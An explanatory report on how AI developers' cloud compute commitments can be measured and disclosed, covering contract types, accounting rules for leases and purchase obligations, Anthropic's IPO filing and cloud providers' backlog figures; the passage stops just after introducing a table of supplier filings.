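# Measuring and Reporting the Compute That AI Developers Commit to Through Cloud Contracts

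## What a compute commitment is and why governments might want to see it

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In training, a model learns from data. Inference is the running of a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both take place in data centres, which for the most advanced models house tens of thousands of specialised chips. A company that trains models (a developer) can build its own data centre, but developers often rent compute instead, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the large upfront cost of building and the economies of scale that big operators enjoy. Companies that rent out compute are called providers. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run general-purpose clouds and are called hyperscalers. Firms that mainly rent out AI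 chips, such as Lambda, are called neoclouds.

A compute commitment is a contractual promise to buy, lease or pay for compute over a stated future period. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half of the total due through 2030. A government that could read such contracts from all the large developers would learn something about who will control how much compute, and when. How much it would learn depends on the kind of contract, because the arrangements loosely called cloud deals contain quite different promises.

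### Ways to obtain compute without owning it

On-demand rental is the simplest arrangement. The developer rents machines when it needs them, pays by the hour or the second, and stops when it likes. Neither side promises anything in advance, so the provider may have no suitable chips free when the developer asks. On-demand rental therefore supplies compute without creating a compute commitment.

With reserved capacity, the developer pays for a set number of machines over a set period, which may be a few days or several years, whether or not it uses them. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, warns that agreements often refer to "capacity" without defining it precisely. It advises customers to check whether the machines are shared or dedicated and whether the provider may substitute other hardware.

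Under a minimum-spend contract, the developer commits to spend at least a set amount of money with the provider over the term. The amount can be many billions of dollars, and the contract need not specify any chips. The developer typically keeps some freedom to choose which services to buy. If it spends less than the minimum, it still owes the full minimum. Lawyers call this a take-or-pay term, and the payment that covers the shortfall is a true-up. Anthropic has such an arrangement with Google. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

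A developer that leases identified chips has the use of particular machines for the whole term. This is like renting a car for five years, rather than hailing a taxi as in on-demand rental. The lessor owns the machines, but a third company may house and power them.

Finally, a developer can lease a whole data centre. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners secure the real estate, power and facilities and then manage the sites. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic commits to buildings first and to the chips inside them later, and that some of its power and facility terms run for 20 years while its chip leases from Broadcom run for five. A building can take whichever chips are on the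 market when it opens, so somebody who read only the building lease might learn how much electricity the site can draw but nothing about its chips.

Large developers hold several of these contracts at once, and adding them up can count the same compute twice. For example, a developer might lease a building under one contract and the chips inside it under another. Global Data Center Hub notes that the measures in Anthropic's filing overlap for similar reasons, and that the totals people cite differ because they measure different layers.

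### Promised, delivered, available and used compute

Even a contract that names a specific number of chips describes only promised compute. Delivered compute is what the provider has installed and handed over. Available compute is the delivered compute that the developer can use at a given moment, excluding any that is faulty, under maintenance or diverted to other customers. Used compute is the part of the available compute that is running work.

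A developer can sign a contract for compute long before receiving it. According to Global Data Center Hub, as of 30 June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, with start dates between 2026 and 2028, so none of that sum was for compute it already had.

Even after capacity is delivered, it may not be available to the customer. Many cloud agreements oblige the provider only to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply capacity, as Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* (2026) points out, and providers often keep broad rights to allocate machines among customers and prioritize certain workloads. In a shortage, a customer with a signed commitment may have little recourse. The customer also has to forecast its needs years ahead, and if it forecasts too high, it pays for machines it doesn't use.

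An invented example shows how much the four quantities can differ. A developer signs a three-year contract for 30,000 identical chips at $20,000 per chip per year. The provider is to install 10,000 of them at the start of each year, but the second batch arrives six months late. Faults and maintenance keep one chip in ten out of service. The developer uses nearly all the available capacity for the first two years, but in the third it needs less than it ordered. The table is in chip-years (one chip for one year).

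| | Promised | Delivered | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Year 2 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 13,500 | 13,000 |
| Year 3 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 55,000 | 49,500 | 39,500 |

A press release about this contract would probably mention 30,000 chips and three years. A reader who multiplied the two would expect 90,000 chip-years, but the contract promises only 60,000. In month 15, the developer has 10,000 chips instead of the 20,000 it should have, and by the end of the contract it has used about two thirds of the chip-years the provider promised.

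The contract is worth $1.2 billion at signature. If the developer pays only for chips it has received, it pays $1.1 billion, including full price for the 9,000 chips that sit idle in the third year. Payment terms vary in real contracts. The provider Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), whereas Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon are due regardless of use.

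A developer's long-term commitments can understate the compute it uses as well as overstate it. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit when demand exceeds its contracted capacity.

### The units

Contracts, company accounts and government rules express compute in different units. Dollars measure what the developer will pay, which depends on the price as well as the quantity. A count of chips does not reflect differences in speed between chip models. Megawatts measure the electrical power that a data centre can draw. Total processing performance (TPP), which comes from US export controls, is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. H100-equivalents measure a mix of chips by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022,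 that would have the same computing power. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, in effect a single addition or multiplication, and developers and regulators use it to measure the compute used to train a model.

Of these units, only FLOP count work done. A figure in chips, megawatts, TPP or H100-equivalents describes capacity, and converting it to an amount of work requires knowing how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used.

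### Why governments look at compute

Compute governance is the use of computing power as a point at which governments can observe or influence AI development. The case for it starts from a physical difference between compute and the other two main inputs to an AI model, algorithms and data. A researcher can carry an algorithm to another company in her head, and a dataset can be copied while the original stays in place, so neither gives an outsider much to count. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. Few firms can make the most advanced ones, they sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and a chip that is busy with one developer's work is not available to another. If the developer rents the chips, there is also an invoice.

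Cloud providers' billing records matter because governments otherwise depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. Heim and colleagues argue that self-reporting may be unreliable, since developers have growing incentives to obscure the results, and that providers could give governments a second source. A provider already holds billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues describe four possible roles for providers, which could secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by restricting access. They compare these roles to those of airlines, which check passengers' identities, and banks, which keep records to help prevent money laundering. To report compute commitments, a provider would mainly act as a record keeper, but its records would also cover compute that nobody has used yet.

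Governments often set a threshold of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a duty applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Such thresholds are practical because developers can estimate the figure before training begins, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and most companies are unaffected. Heim and colleagues expect the burden of their proposals to fall on the few customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

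Compute is still a crude proxy. Better algorithms allow later developers to reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold loses its meaning over time. A training threshold also leaves out the compute a developer uses afterwards, for instance to let a model reason for longer or to run many copies of it as research assistants. A record of a developer's total compute would capture more of this use, because it covers experiments, training and inference. But the total is a poor guide to danger because a company with many customers needs a great deal of compute just to serve them.

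### What a contract adds and what it leaves out

Contracts give a government more time to prepare than usage data, which exist only once the chips are running. Anthropic says in its filing that it buys compute 12 to 18 months before the compute becomes available, as Tom's Hardware and Global Data Center Hub both report. In the invented example, an official who saw the contract at signature would know two years ahead that the developer was due to hold 30,000 chips at the start of the third year, while a colleague with only the first year's usage records would see 8,500. A minimum payment that the developer owes regardless of use is also better evidence of its plans than a public announcement, because it is expensive to promise.

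With a year's warning, a government could decide which developers most need outside evaluation and recruit the staff to carry it out. It could also notice that one company was about to hold far more compute than its rivals. If developers or states had agreed to slow down, the government could check whether their compute orders were consistent with the agreement. The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to pace automated AI development, and advance information about compute could serve that purpose.

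The warning is less reliable when a developer can leave the contract early. Anthropic can leave some of its largest agreements on 90 days' notice, so a figure for those agreements that runs to 2029 is closer to an option than a promise. Contracts with outside providers also leave out the compute that a developer owns. Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a company that mostly supplies its own compute. They want any oversight scheme to cover internal supply, so that a developer cannot avoid oversight by not counting itself as a customer.

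Readers can learn very little from a cloud contract about what the compute will be used for, because chips that train a model in March can serve customers in April. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware. Its accounts show that less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Nobody could have worked that out from the contracts, and the split may be quite different a year later.

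Providers can see somewhat more than the contract contains. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute a workload used, without reading confidential material. It could not tell which data went into the model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Each provider also sees only the work that runs on its own machines, and Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that distributes workloads among four families of chips and several clouds. A government would still have to ask the developer which model a given block of compute had produced.

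## What developers disclose in their own filings

A private company can keep its compute contracts secret, but it has to reveal much more when it offers shares to the public, because buyers need to know what it has promised to pay. In the United States, the company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published the S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

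Anthropic would be the first standalone developer of the most advanced models to list its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), which describes the prospectus as the clearest view yet of how such companies pay for their models. Anthropic prepared the prospectus for investors, who want to know how much cash will leave the company and when, so a government that wants to know about compute has to work with figures meant for another purpose.

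### The main contracts

The table gives the terms of Anthropic's largest supply contracts. Tom's Hardware compiled most of these terms from the October S-1. The Google minimum is the higher figure from the November amendment, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports. TPUs (tensor processing units) are Google's AI chips, which Broadcom produces.

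| Supplier | Amount | Dates | When Anthropic can cancel | Kind of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for a material breach that Amazon fails to remedy | Cloud services, including Amazon's Trainium chips |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for a material breach that Google fails to remedy | Cloud services on TPUs |
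| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a material breach that Microsoft fails to remedy, or for batches it does not deliver | Cloud services on Nvidia chips |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, some running since 2026, more from 2027 | Only on a default | Leased TPU equipment |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems |
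| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its building in time | Nvidia chips |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only for a material breach that AMD fails to remedy | AMD MI450 chips |

Anthropic also has a contract with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion, which it can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

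Amazon's amount is a minimum, Nscale's is a maximum and AMD's is an expected amount. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon's contract has a true-up clause, so if Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of services by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion to reach the $110 billion minimum. That minimum averages about $11 billion a year, but the total and end date don't show whether spending will be even. Tom's Hardware expects payments to rise as suppliers deliver more capacity.

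A commitment to pay for capacity regardless of use can also depend on the provider delivering that capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and notes that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver capacity. If a provider's data centre opens two years late, the developer neither receives nor pays for that compute during the delay, even if the contract is firm.

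The amounts also changed quickly. In the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, the minimum was $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these had risen to $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion by the public S-1. A week later, Google's rose again to $121.3 billion. Anyone who had copied the September figures into a public record would have understated the two contracts by almost $24 billion within about five weeks.

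### How accounting rules sort the contracts

A promise made in 2026 to buy compute in 2030 is not yet a debt, because the supplier has not delivered anything, so the promise stays off the balance sheet. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules, instead requires companies to describe some of these promises in notes to their accounts. Which note a cloud contract goes into depends on whether it is a purchase of services or a lease.

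Purchases of services fall under the rules on unconditional purchase obligations. An unconditional purchase obligation is a promise to pay fixed or minimum amounts for goods or services in the future, and take-or-pay contracts are a standard example. A company must disclose one that is not already on its balance sheet if the contract meets three conditions:

- The company cannot cancel it, or could do so only in some remote event, with the other side's agreement, or by paying a penalty so large that it will almost certainly continue.
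- The contract helped to arrange the financing of the facilities that will supply the goods or services.
- More than a year of the term remains.

The company then reports the fixed part of the obligation, in total and, where it can, for each of the next five years. It only has to describe the nature of any variable payments. Companies often report other firm purchase commitments too, because the SEC separately asks them to explain their material cash needs. Under these rules, filings give a figure for the minimum payments to Google but may give only a description of an agreement like AMD's, which has no fixed sum.

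Leases have their own rules, and a contract contains one if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. An asset is identified if the contract specifies it or if the supplier has only one asset that could do the job. Even then, it is not identified if the supplier can in practice swap it for another throughout the term and would profit from doing so. A share of a larger pool of machines counts as identified only if it is physically distinct or amounts to nearly the whole pool. The customer controls the asset if it receives substantially all the economic benefit from its use and decides how and for what purpose to use it.

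Suppose two developers each pay a provider $200 million a year for 10,000 chips. Developer A gets the chips in one hall and decides what runs on them, and its contract lets the provider replace a chip only when it breaks. Developer B gets the equivalent of 10,000 chips from a fleet of 200,000, and the provider moves B's work around the fleet to keep the machines full. A has a lease and B has bought a service, although both may train the same model. Morgan Lewis advises customers to check the substitution clause for practical reasons, but the clause can also change where a contract appears in the accounts.

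A customer puts a lease on its balance sheet once the lease begins. Until then, it reports the lease in a note on leases that it has signed but that have not started. Much of Anthropic's future compute appears in that note. Its unstarted leases totalled $321.4 billion at the end of June 2026, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. That total is roughly twice the rent due on the Broadcom equipment, so Anthropic must have other large leases too, presumably for data centres. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that the loans that paid for some of the leased chips are on the books of a separate financing company. Anthropic's accounts therefore show the rent but not that debt.

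Outsiders may struggle to tell whether some contracts are leases. Mint describes Amazon's Rainier campus as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, so it sounds like an identified asset. Whether Anthropic leases any of it would depend on details such as Amazon's right to substitute machines and who directs their use. A government that compared developers by their purchase commitments alone could rank them wrongly because one had signed more leases. Neither set of rules requires a company to report chips or megawatts, and both have exemptions for contracts of a year or less.

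### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November 2026, journalists and Anthropic published at least seven totals for the company's commitments. The largest was more than 16 times the smallest.

| Total | When it applies or appeared | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | 31 December 2025 | Fixed or minimum purchase commitments, without leases |
| $417 billion | Probably the first part of 2026 | Agreements with several suppliers, with terms of one to 20 years |
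| $518 billion | Draft that Reuters saw in September 2026 | Contracts with six partners, including cancellable and expected sums |
| $542–567 billion | October 2026 | The $417 billion plus an estimated $125–150 billion of future TPU capacity |
| About $807 billion | 26 October 2026 | A press sum of the named deals, with the estimate at its upper end |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November 2026 | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
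| $900.9 billion | 10 November 2026 | The same total, updated |

Two of these figures are for the end of 2025, but they differ widely. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which retells a report by Fortune, dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. Global Data Center Hub gives $54.6 billion of purchase commitments for the same day. Leases don't explain the difference, since adding the $50.2 billion of unstarted leases gives only about $105 billion, and the two measures may overlap. The larger figure is also less plausible for that date because Anthropic struck its present Amazon deal in April 2026 and its SpaceX deal after that.

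Purchase commitments at the end of 2025 were therefore $54.6 billion. The $417 billion most likely comes from a note to the 2025 accounts about agreements that Anthropic signed after the year ended. Companies add such notes when something important happens before they publish the accounts. A reader can easily mistake the date of the accounts for the date of the agreements.

The $518 billion total can be reconstructed from the September draft, where the amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD add up to $518.2 billion. The first four come to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Reuters describes as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of about $450 billion, which covers cloud agreements and is too small to include the Broadcom leases as well.

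IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes the $807 billion to MarketWatch and warns that it mixes firm commitments with potential spending. Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion by adding the deals in the public S-1. Its upper figure is higher than the $518 billion because it includes Nscale and Lambda ($85.9 billion together), larger amounts for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google ($52.9 billion more), and $150 billion for TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. That $150 billion, more than half of the difference, is an estimate that Anthropic does not count among its commitments.

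Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion excludes that estimate and is still larger. Without the estimate, the deals that Tom's Hardware lists come to about $657 billion, so about $238 billion must come from elsewhere. Google's higher minimum accounts for $6.8 billion of this, and interest on the Broadcom leases may account for more. Much of the rest is probably for buildings and power. The dated contracts in the table all end by 2036, but Anthropic's payments run to 2045, which fits the 20-year terms of some of its power and facility agreements. If buildings and power do explain much of the gap, adding up chip contracts misses a large part of what Anthropic has promised to pay, and the official total is a poor measure of chips.

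Not all of the $895.4 billion is firm. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of it comes from agreements that a party can end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval. Subtracting this leaves about $682 billion. Anthropic also estimates that it will pay another $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed sum, which would bring the full $895.4 billion to more than $1 trillion. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) puts this additional spending at $125–150 billion, but it counts only Google's chips. AMD's contract, which also has no fixed sum, could explain most of the difference.

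The near-term commitments are firmer. Only $4.3 billion (6%) of the $69.8 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026 is terminable or conditional, compared with about a quarter of everything due later. The updated total has a similar schedule, with $70.7 billion due within the year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). An official forecasting Anthropic's compute could put much more weight on the first-year figure than on the headline total.

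Anthropic's ability to meet even its firm commitments depends on funding. Infobae notes that the commitments were almost seven times the $132 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, though that sum would cover nearly twice the first year's payments. Anthropic's suppliers are helping to finance the commitments. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches certain capacity milestones, according to Mint. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. Some suppliers also rely on outside lenders to buy chips and build sites, and Anthropic warns that it may receive capacity late or not at all if that funding becomes unavailable.

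### What investors were not told

Anthropic's public S-1 left its total blank for a week. Companies often leave blanks in a prospectus and fill them in before the sale, though IBTimes UK describes the figure as redacted. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) finds the empty table of contractual obligations more unusual. The table was blank in the first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the October S-1, so SEC staff who relied on those documents had no total either. Anthropic filled in the main figures on 2 November, five months after it submitted the first draft and two weeks before the planned listing. A government relying on share prospectuses for early warning would have had to wait until then.

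Anthropic's October S-1 still gave no percentages for how its compute divides among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, and no breakdown of its Amazon spending by chip, according to Tom's Hardware. This matters because a dollar may buy quite different amounts of compute on different chips. At least $110 billion goes to Amazon, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that will pay for Trainium rather than other hardware or services.

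The S-1 also gave no gigawatts, so power figures have to come from other sources. Reuters' *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*, citing an unnamed source, puts the Nscale agreement at about 460 megawatts over six years. When Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft in November 2025, the announcement mentioned up to one gigawatt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. The minimum commitment has since grown by half, but the power may not have grown in proportion, because the price or the mix of services may have changed.

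Some costs have no fixed amount to report. Global Data Center Hub describes power arrangements in which Anthropic must cover fuel costs, with no upper limit. Infobae reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, beyond its contracted capacity.

### Developers without a prospectus

OpenAI has published no comparable document. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has filed confidentially for a listing, and Hindustan Times reports that it has postponed the listing until next year. US rules require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offer to investors, so OpenAI may disclose little about its contracts until shortly before those presentations.

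The best-known figure for OpenAI's compute is the $500 billion of Stargate, its data-centre programme. Reuters calls this a plan and says that OpenAI expects to share the cost with the investment firm SoftBank, the cloud provider Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The figure is a target for several companies' construction spending, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's $895.4 billion, which is a single company's total of purchase contracts and leases. The $500 billion alone does not show OpenAI's share, or how much of that share OpenAI has already promised to pay.

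Anthropic's deals were reported in the news before its prospectus appeared, so they give some idea of how announcements compare with contracts. The dollar amounts in the early reports were close or too low. Associated Press' *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (2026) gave $100 billion over ten years for a contract whose minimum turned out to be $110 billion. The Nscale contract was reported as $45 billion and listed in the filing as $44.6 billion.

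The reports were less useful on the contracts' terms. Headlines don't show that $44.6 billion is the most Anthropic might pay Nscale, while $110 billion is the least it might pay Amazon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (the headline is in Singapore dollars) put the Lambda deal at US$35 billion, which is almost exactly the part of the contract that either side can end if Lambda fails to secure its building. Bloomberg also lists a $50 billion deal with the data-centre company Fluidstack. Anthropic names Fluidstack in the S-1 as a provider of data-centre services, but Tom's Hardware's list of the main contracts has no matching amount.

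These comparisons probably make announcements look more reliable than they generally are, because they cover only deals that had become contracts by the time Anthropic filed. A plan such as Stargate can shrink, change partners or move to other sites before anyone signs a binding agreement. It can also overlap with contracts that the partners announce separately. However, several of OpenAI's suppliers are publicly listed and must report on their own contracts.

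## What cloud providers disclose about their customers

Publicly listed cloud providers report every quarter how much revenue they still expect from signed contracts. A government that wanted to know about OpenAI's compute contracts could therefore start with the accounts of suppliers such as Microsoft and Oracle, without waiting for OpenAI's prospectus. But the revenue figure combines all of a provider's customers, and providers rarely publish one developer's share.

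### Remaining performance obligations

The accounting measure is remaining performance obligations (RPO), the part of the price of signed contracts that covers services the provider has not yet delivered. The invented contract for 30,000 chips would add $1.2 billion to the provider's RPO at signature. After the first year, the provider has earned $200 million, so $1.0 billion remains. At the end of the second year, just before the last batch of chips arrives, RPO from the contract has halved to $600 million, while the developer has gone from no chips to 20,000. A provider's RPO can therefore fall while its customers' compute is growing.

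US accounting rules require listed companies to publish RPO in their quarterly and annual reports and to explain when they expect to earn it, either with amounts for stated periods or in words. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it expected to earn roughly 30% of its RPO within 12 months and that the average duration was 2.3 years. Of the $678 billion total at 30 June 2026, it therefore expected to earn about $203 billion by June 2027 and $475 billion later, but a reader cannot tell how much falls in 2029. The timing is the provider's own estimate, and providers earn the revenue later than expected when data centres open late. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that some of the chip capacity Microsoft rents from other companies has been delayed to the first half of 2027.

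RPO leaves out some revenue that a provider confidently expects. Companies may exclude contracts of a year or less, and usually exclude payments that depend on how much the customer uses. If a developer commits to spending at least $10 billion and eventually spends $15 billion, RPO when the contract is signed includes only the $10 billion.

Some providers also publish a broader figure that they call backlog. CoreWeave, a neocloud, counts as backlog its RPO plus the revenue it estimates it will earn under committed contracts if it can deliver the capacity, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*. For the quarter to 30 September 2025, CoreWeave told investors it had reached $50 billion of RPO and reported a backlog of $55.6 billion in its Business Wire release. Comparing that backlog with another company's RPO would overstate CoreWeave's relative size by about a tenth.

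### How much of the total one developer owes

Microsoft's remaining performance obligations (RPO) grew by more than $300 billion between June 2025 and September 2026, with most of the growth in one quarter. The figures up to June 2026 come from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, and the September 2026 figure comes from AlphaSense.

| Date | Microsoft's commercial RPO | Change over the quarter |
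|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | $368 billion | – |
| 30 September 2025 | $392 billion | +$24 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $625 billion | +$233 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $627 billion | +$2 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $678 billion | +$51 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $677 billion | –$1 billion |

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter* reports that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's remaining performance obligations (RPO) in December. RPO is contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognized. Microsoft's RPO rose by less than OpenAI's new commitment because Microsoft was also delivering services it had sold earlier.

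OpenAI's share of Microsoft's RPO had probably fallen by June 2026. Microsoft told investors that RPO excluding OpenAI had grown 25% in a year. Total RPO was $368 billion in June 2025, so the part from other customers was at most that amount then and at most about $460 billion a year later. That leaves at least $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32% of the June 2026 total. Microsoft attributed all of the growth in the June quarter to customers other than the developers of the most advanced models, and total RPO had hardly changed in the quarter before. If OpenAI's part had therefore not grown since December, it was at most $281 billion, or 41%.

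These figures are good evidence that a few developers have contracted for much more cloud service than they have received. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier developers, yet OpenAI alone accounted for roughly a third or more of its RPO. The part of RPO due after the next 12 months more than doubled in a year, while the part due sooner grew by 37%. However, RPO exaggerates the weight of customers with long contracts. A developer that signs for seven years adds all seven years of spending to RPO at once, whereas a bank that renews every three years never has more than three years included, even if it is certain to renew.

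CoreWeave's backlog has grown quickly too. It was $55.6 billion in September 2025. Compute Law Blog's *Cloud and hosting agreements and SLAs for AI workloads* gives a figure of $99.4 billion for 31 March 2026, and Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, reports about $104 billion for 30 June. Early in the next quarter, customers committed to more than $25 billion on top of that, according to Pulse 2.0. The June figure therefore left out about a fifth of the contracted revenue by the time CoreWeave published it in August.

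Compute Law Blog reports that Microsoft provided roughly 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, which would be about $3.4 billion. But Microsoft both uses compute and sells it to others, so readers cannot tell from that percentage whose models ran on the chips.

### Why a customer's name does not reveal its compute

Microsoft's RPO covers office software and the commercial part of LinkedIn as well as Azure. When an analyst asked about concentration in October 2025, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the total covered "numerous products" and customers of all sizes, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

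Even OpenAI's part of the total does not measure AI chips. On the July 2026 call, Microsoft listed OpenAI among the customers that use its Cobalt machines, which run on general-purpose processors. Cloud contracts can also cover storage, networking and technical support. The price of AI computing also varies within a single provider. Microsoft said its own Maia 200 AI chip, which OpenAI uses, delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centres. If Microsoft moved $10 billion of OpenAI's work to Maia and passed on the whole saving, OpenAI would get 30% more computing for the same money, and RPO would not change.

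CoreWeave's backlog is a somewhat better guide because the company mainly rents out AI chips. It also publishes its power capacity. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion* gives 1.5 gigawatts in operation and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract for the second quarter of 2026. These are company-wide totals, and dividing them among customers in proportion to backlog would give wrong answers. Suppose two customers each have $10 billion of backlog at the same price per chip, one over two years and the other over five. The first pays $5 billion a year and the second $2 billion, so the first has two and a half times as many chips while both contracts are running.

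### When a provider must disclose a large customer

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much that customer paid. The company does not have to name the customer.

The 10% rule applies to revenue already earned, so it gives little warning of future compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's RPO. In the financial year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion, about 7% of the total. OpenAI's share passed 10% in the quarter to 30 September 2026, when it accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's $92.3 billion in revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). A government that relied on the 10% rule alone would have noticed OpenAI about nine months after its commitment appeared in Microsoft's RPO.

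Microsoft named OpenAI and published the $24.1 billion even though it was below the threshold. It probably did so because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and companies have to report material dealings with businesses in which they hold such large stakes. A developer with no such tie to its provider could pay the same amount without appearing in the accounts.

The $24.1 billion also covers more than cloud services. Where's Your Ed At's *Microsoft disclosures suggest OpenAI sales account for around 70% of FY26 AI* quotes the filing, in which Microsoft states that the amount includes revenue-sharing payments. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its sales, which TechCrunch has reported as 20%, though neither company has confirmed the rate. Infobae notes that Microsoft did not split the $10 billion between revenue sharing and cloud services either.

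OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises them as revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft. If the 20% rate applied, revenue sharing came to about $2.6 billion, or roughly 15% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft that year. Most of the money probably paid for compute, but counting all of it as cloud spending would noticeably overstate OpenAI's cloud bill.

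Anthropic's contracts are too small to trigger the 10% rule at its biggest suppliers. Its minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year. Amazon's annual sales exceed $600 billion, so Anthropic would have to pay it more than $60 billion in a year to reach the threshold. By comparison, $11 billion is more than twice CoreWeave's 2025 revenue.

A separate rule requires companies to file any contract on which their business substantially depends, although they can black out some commercially sensitive terms. SpaceX described its agreement with Anthropic in its prospectus without filing it as a material contract. In a letter of 29 May 2026, which Cape Fear Advisors found, SEC staff asked SpaceX how it had considered the rule for this agreement.

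### Looking for Anthropic in its suppliers' filings

Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that mentioned Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Most had nothing to do with compute and came from investment funds that held a stake in the company. The table shows what the firm found when it looked for Anthropic's supply contracts. TeraWulf is a data-centre company.

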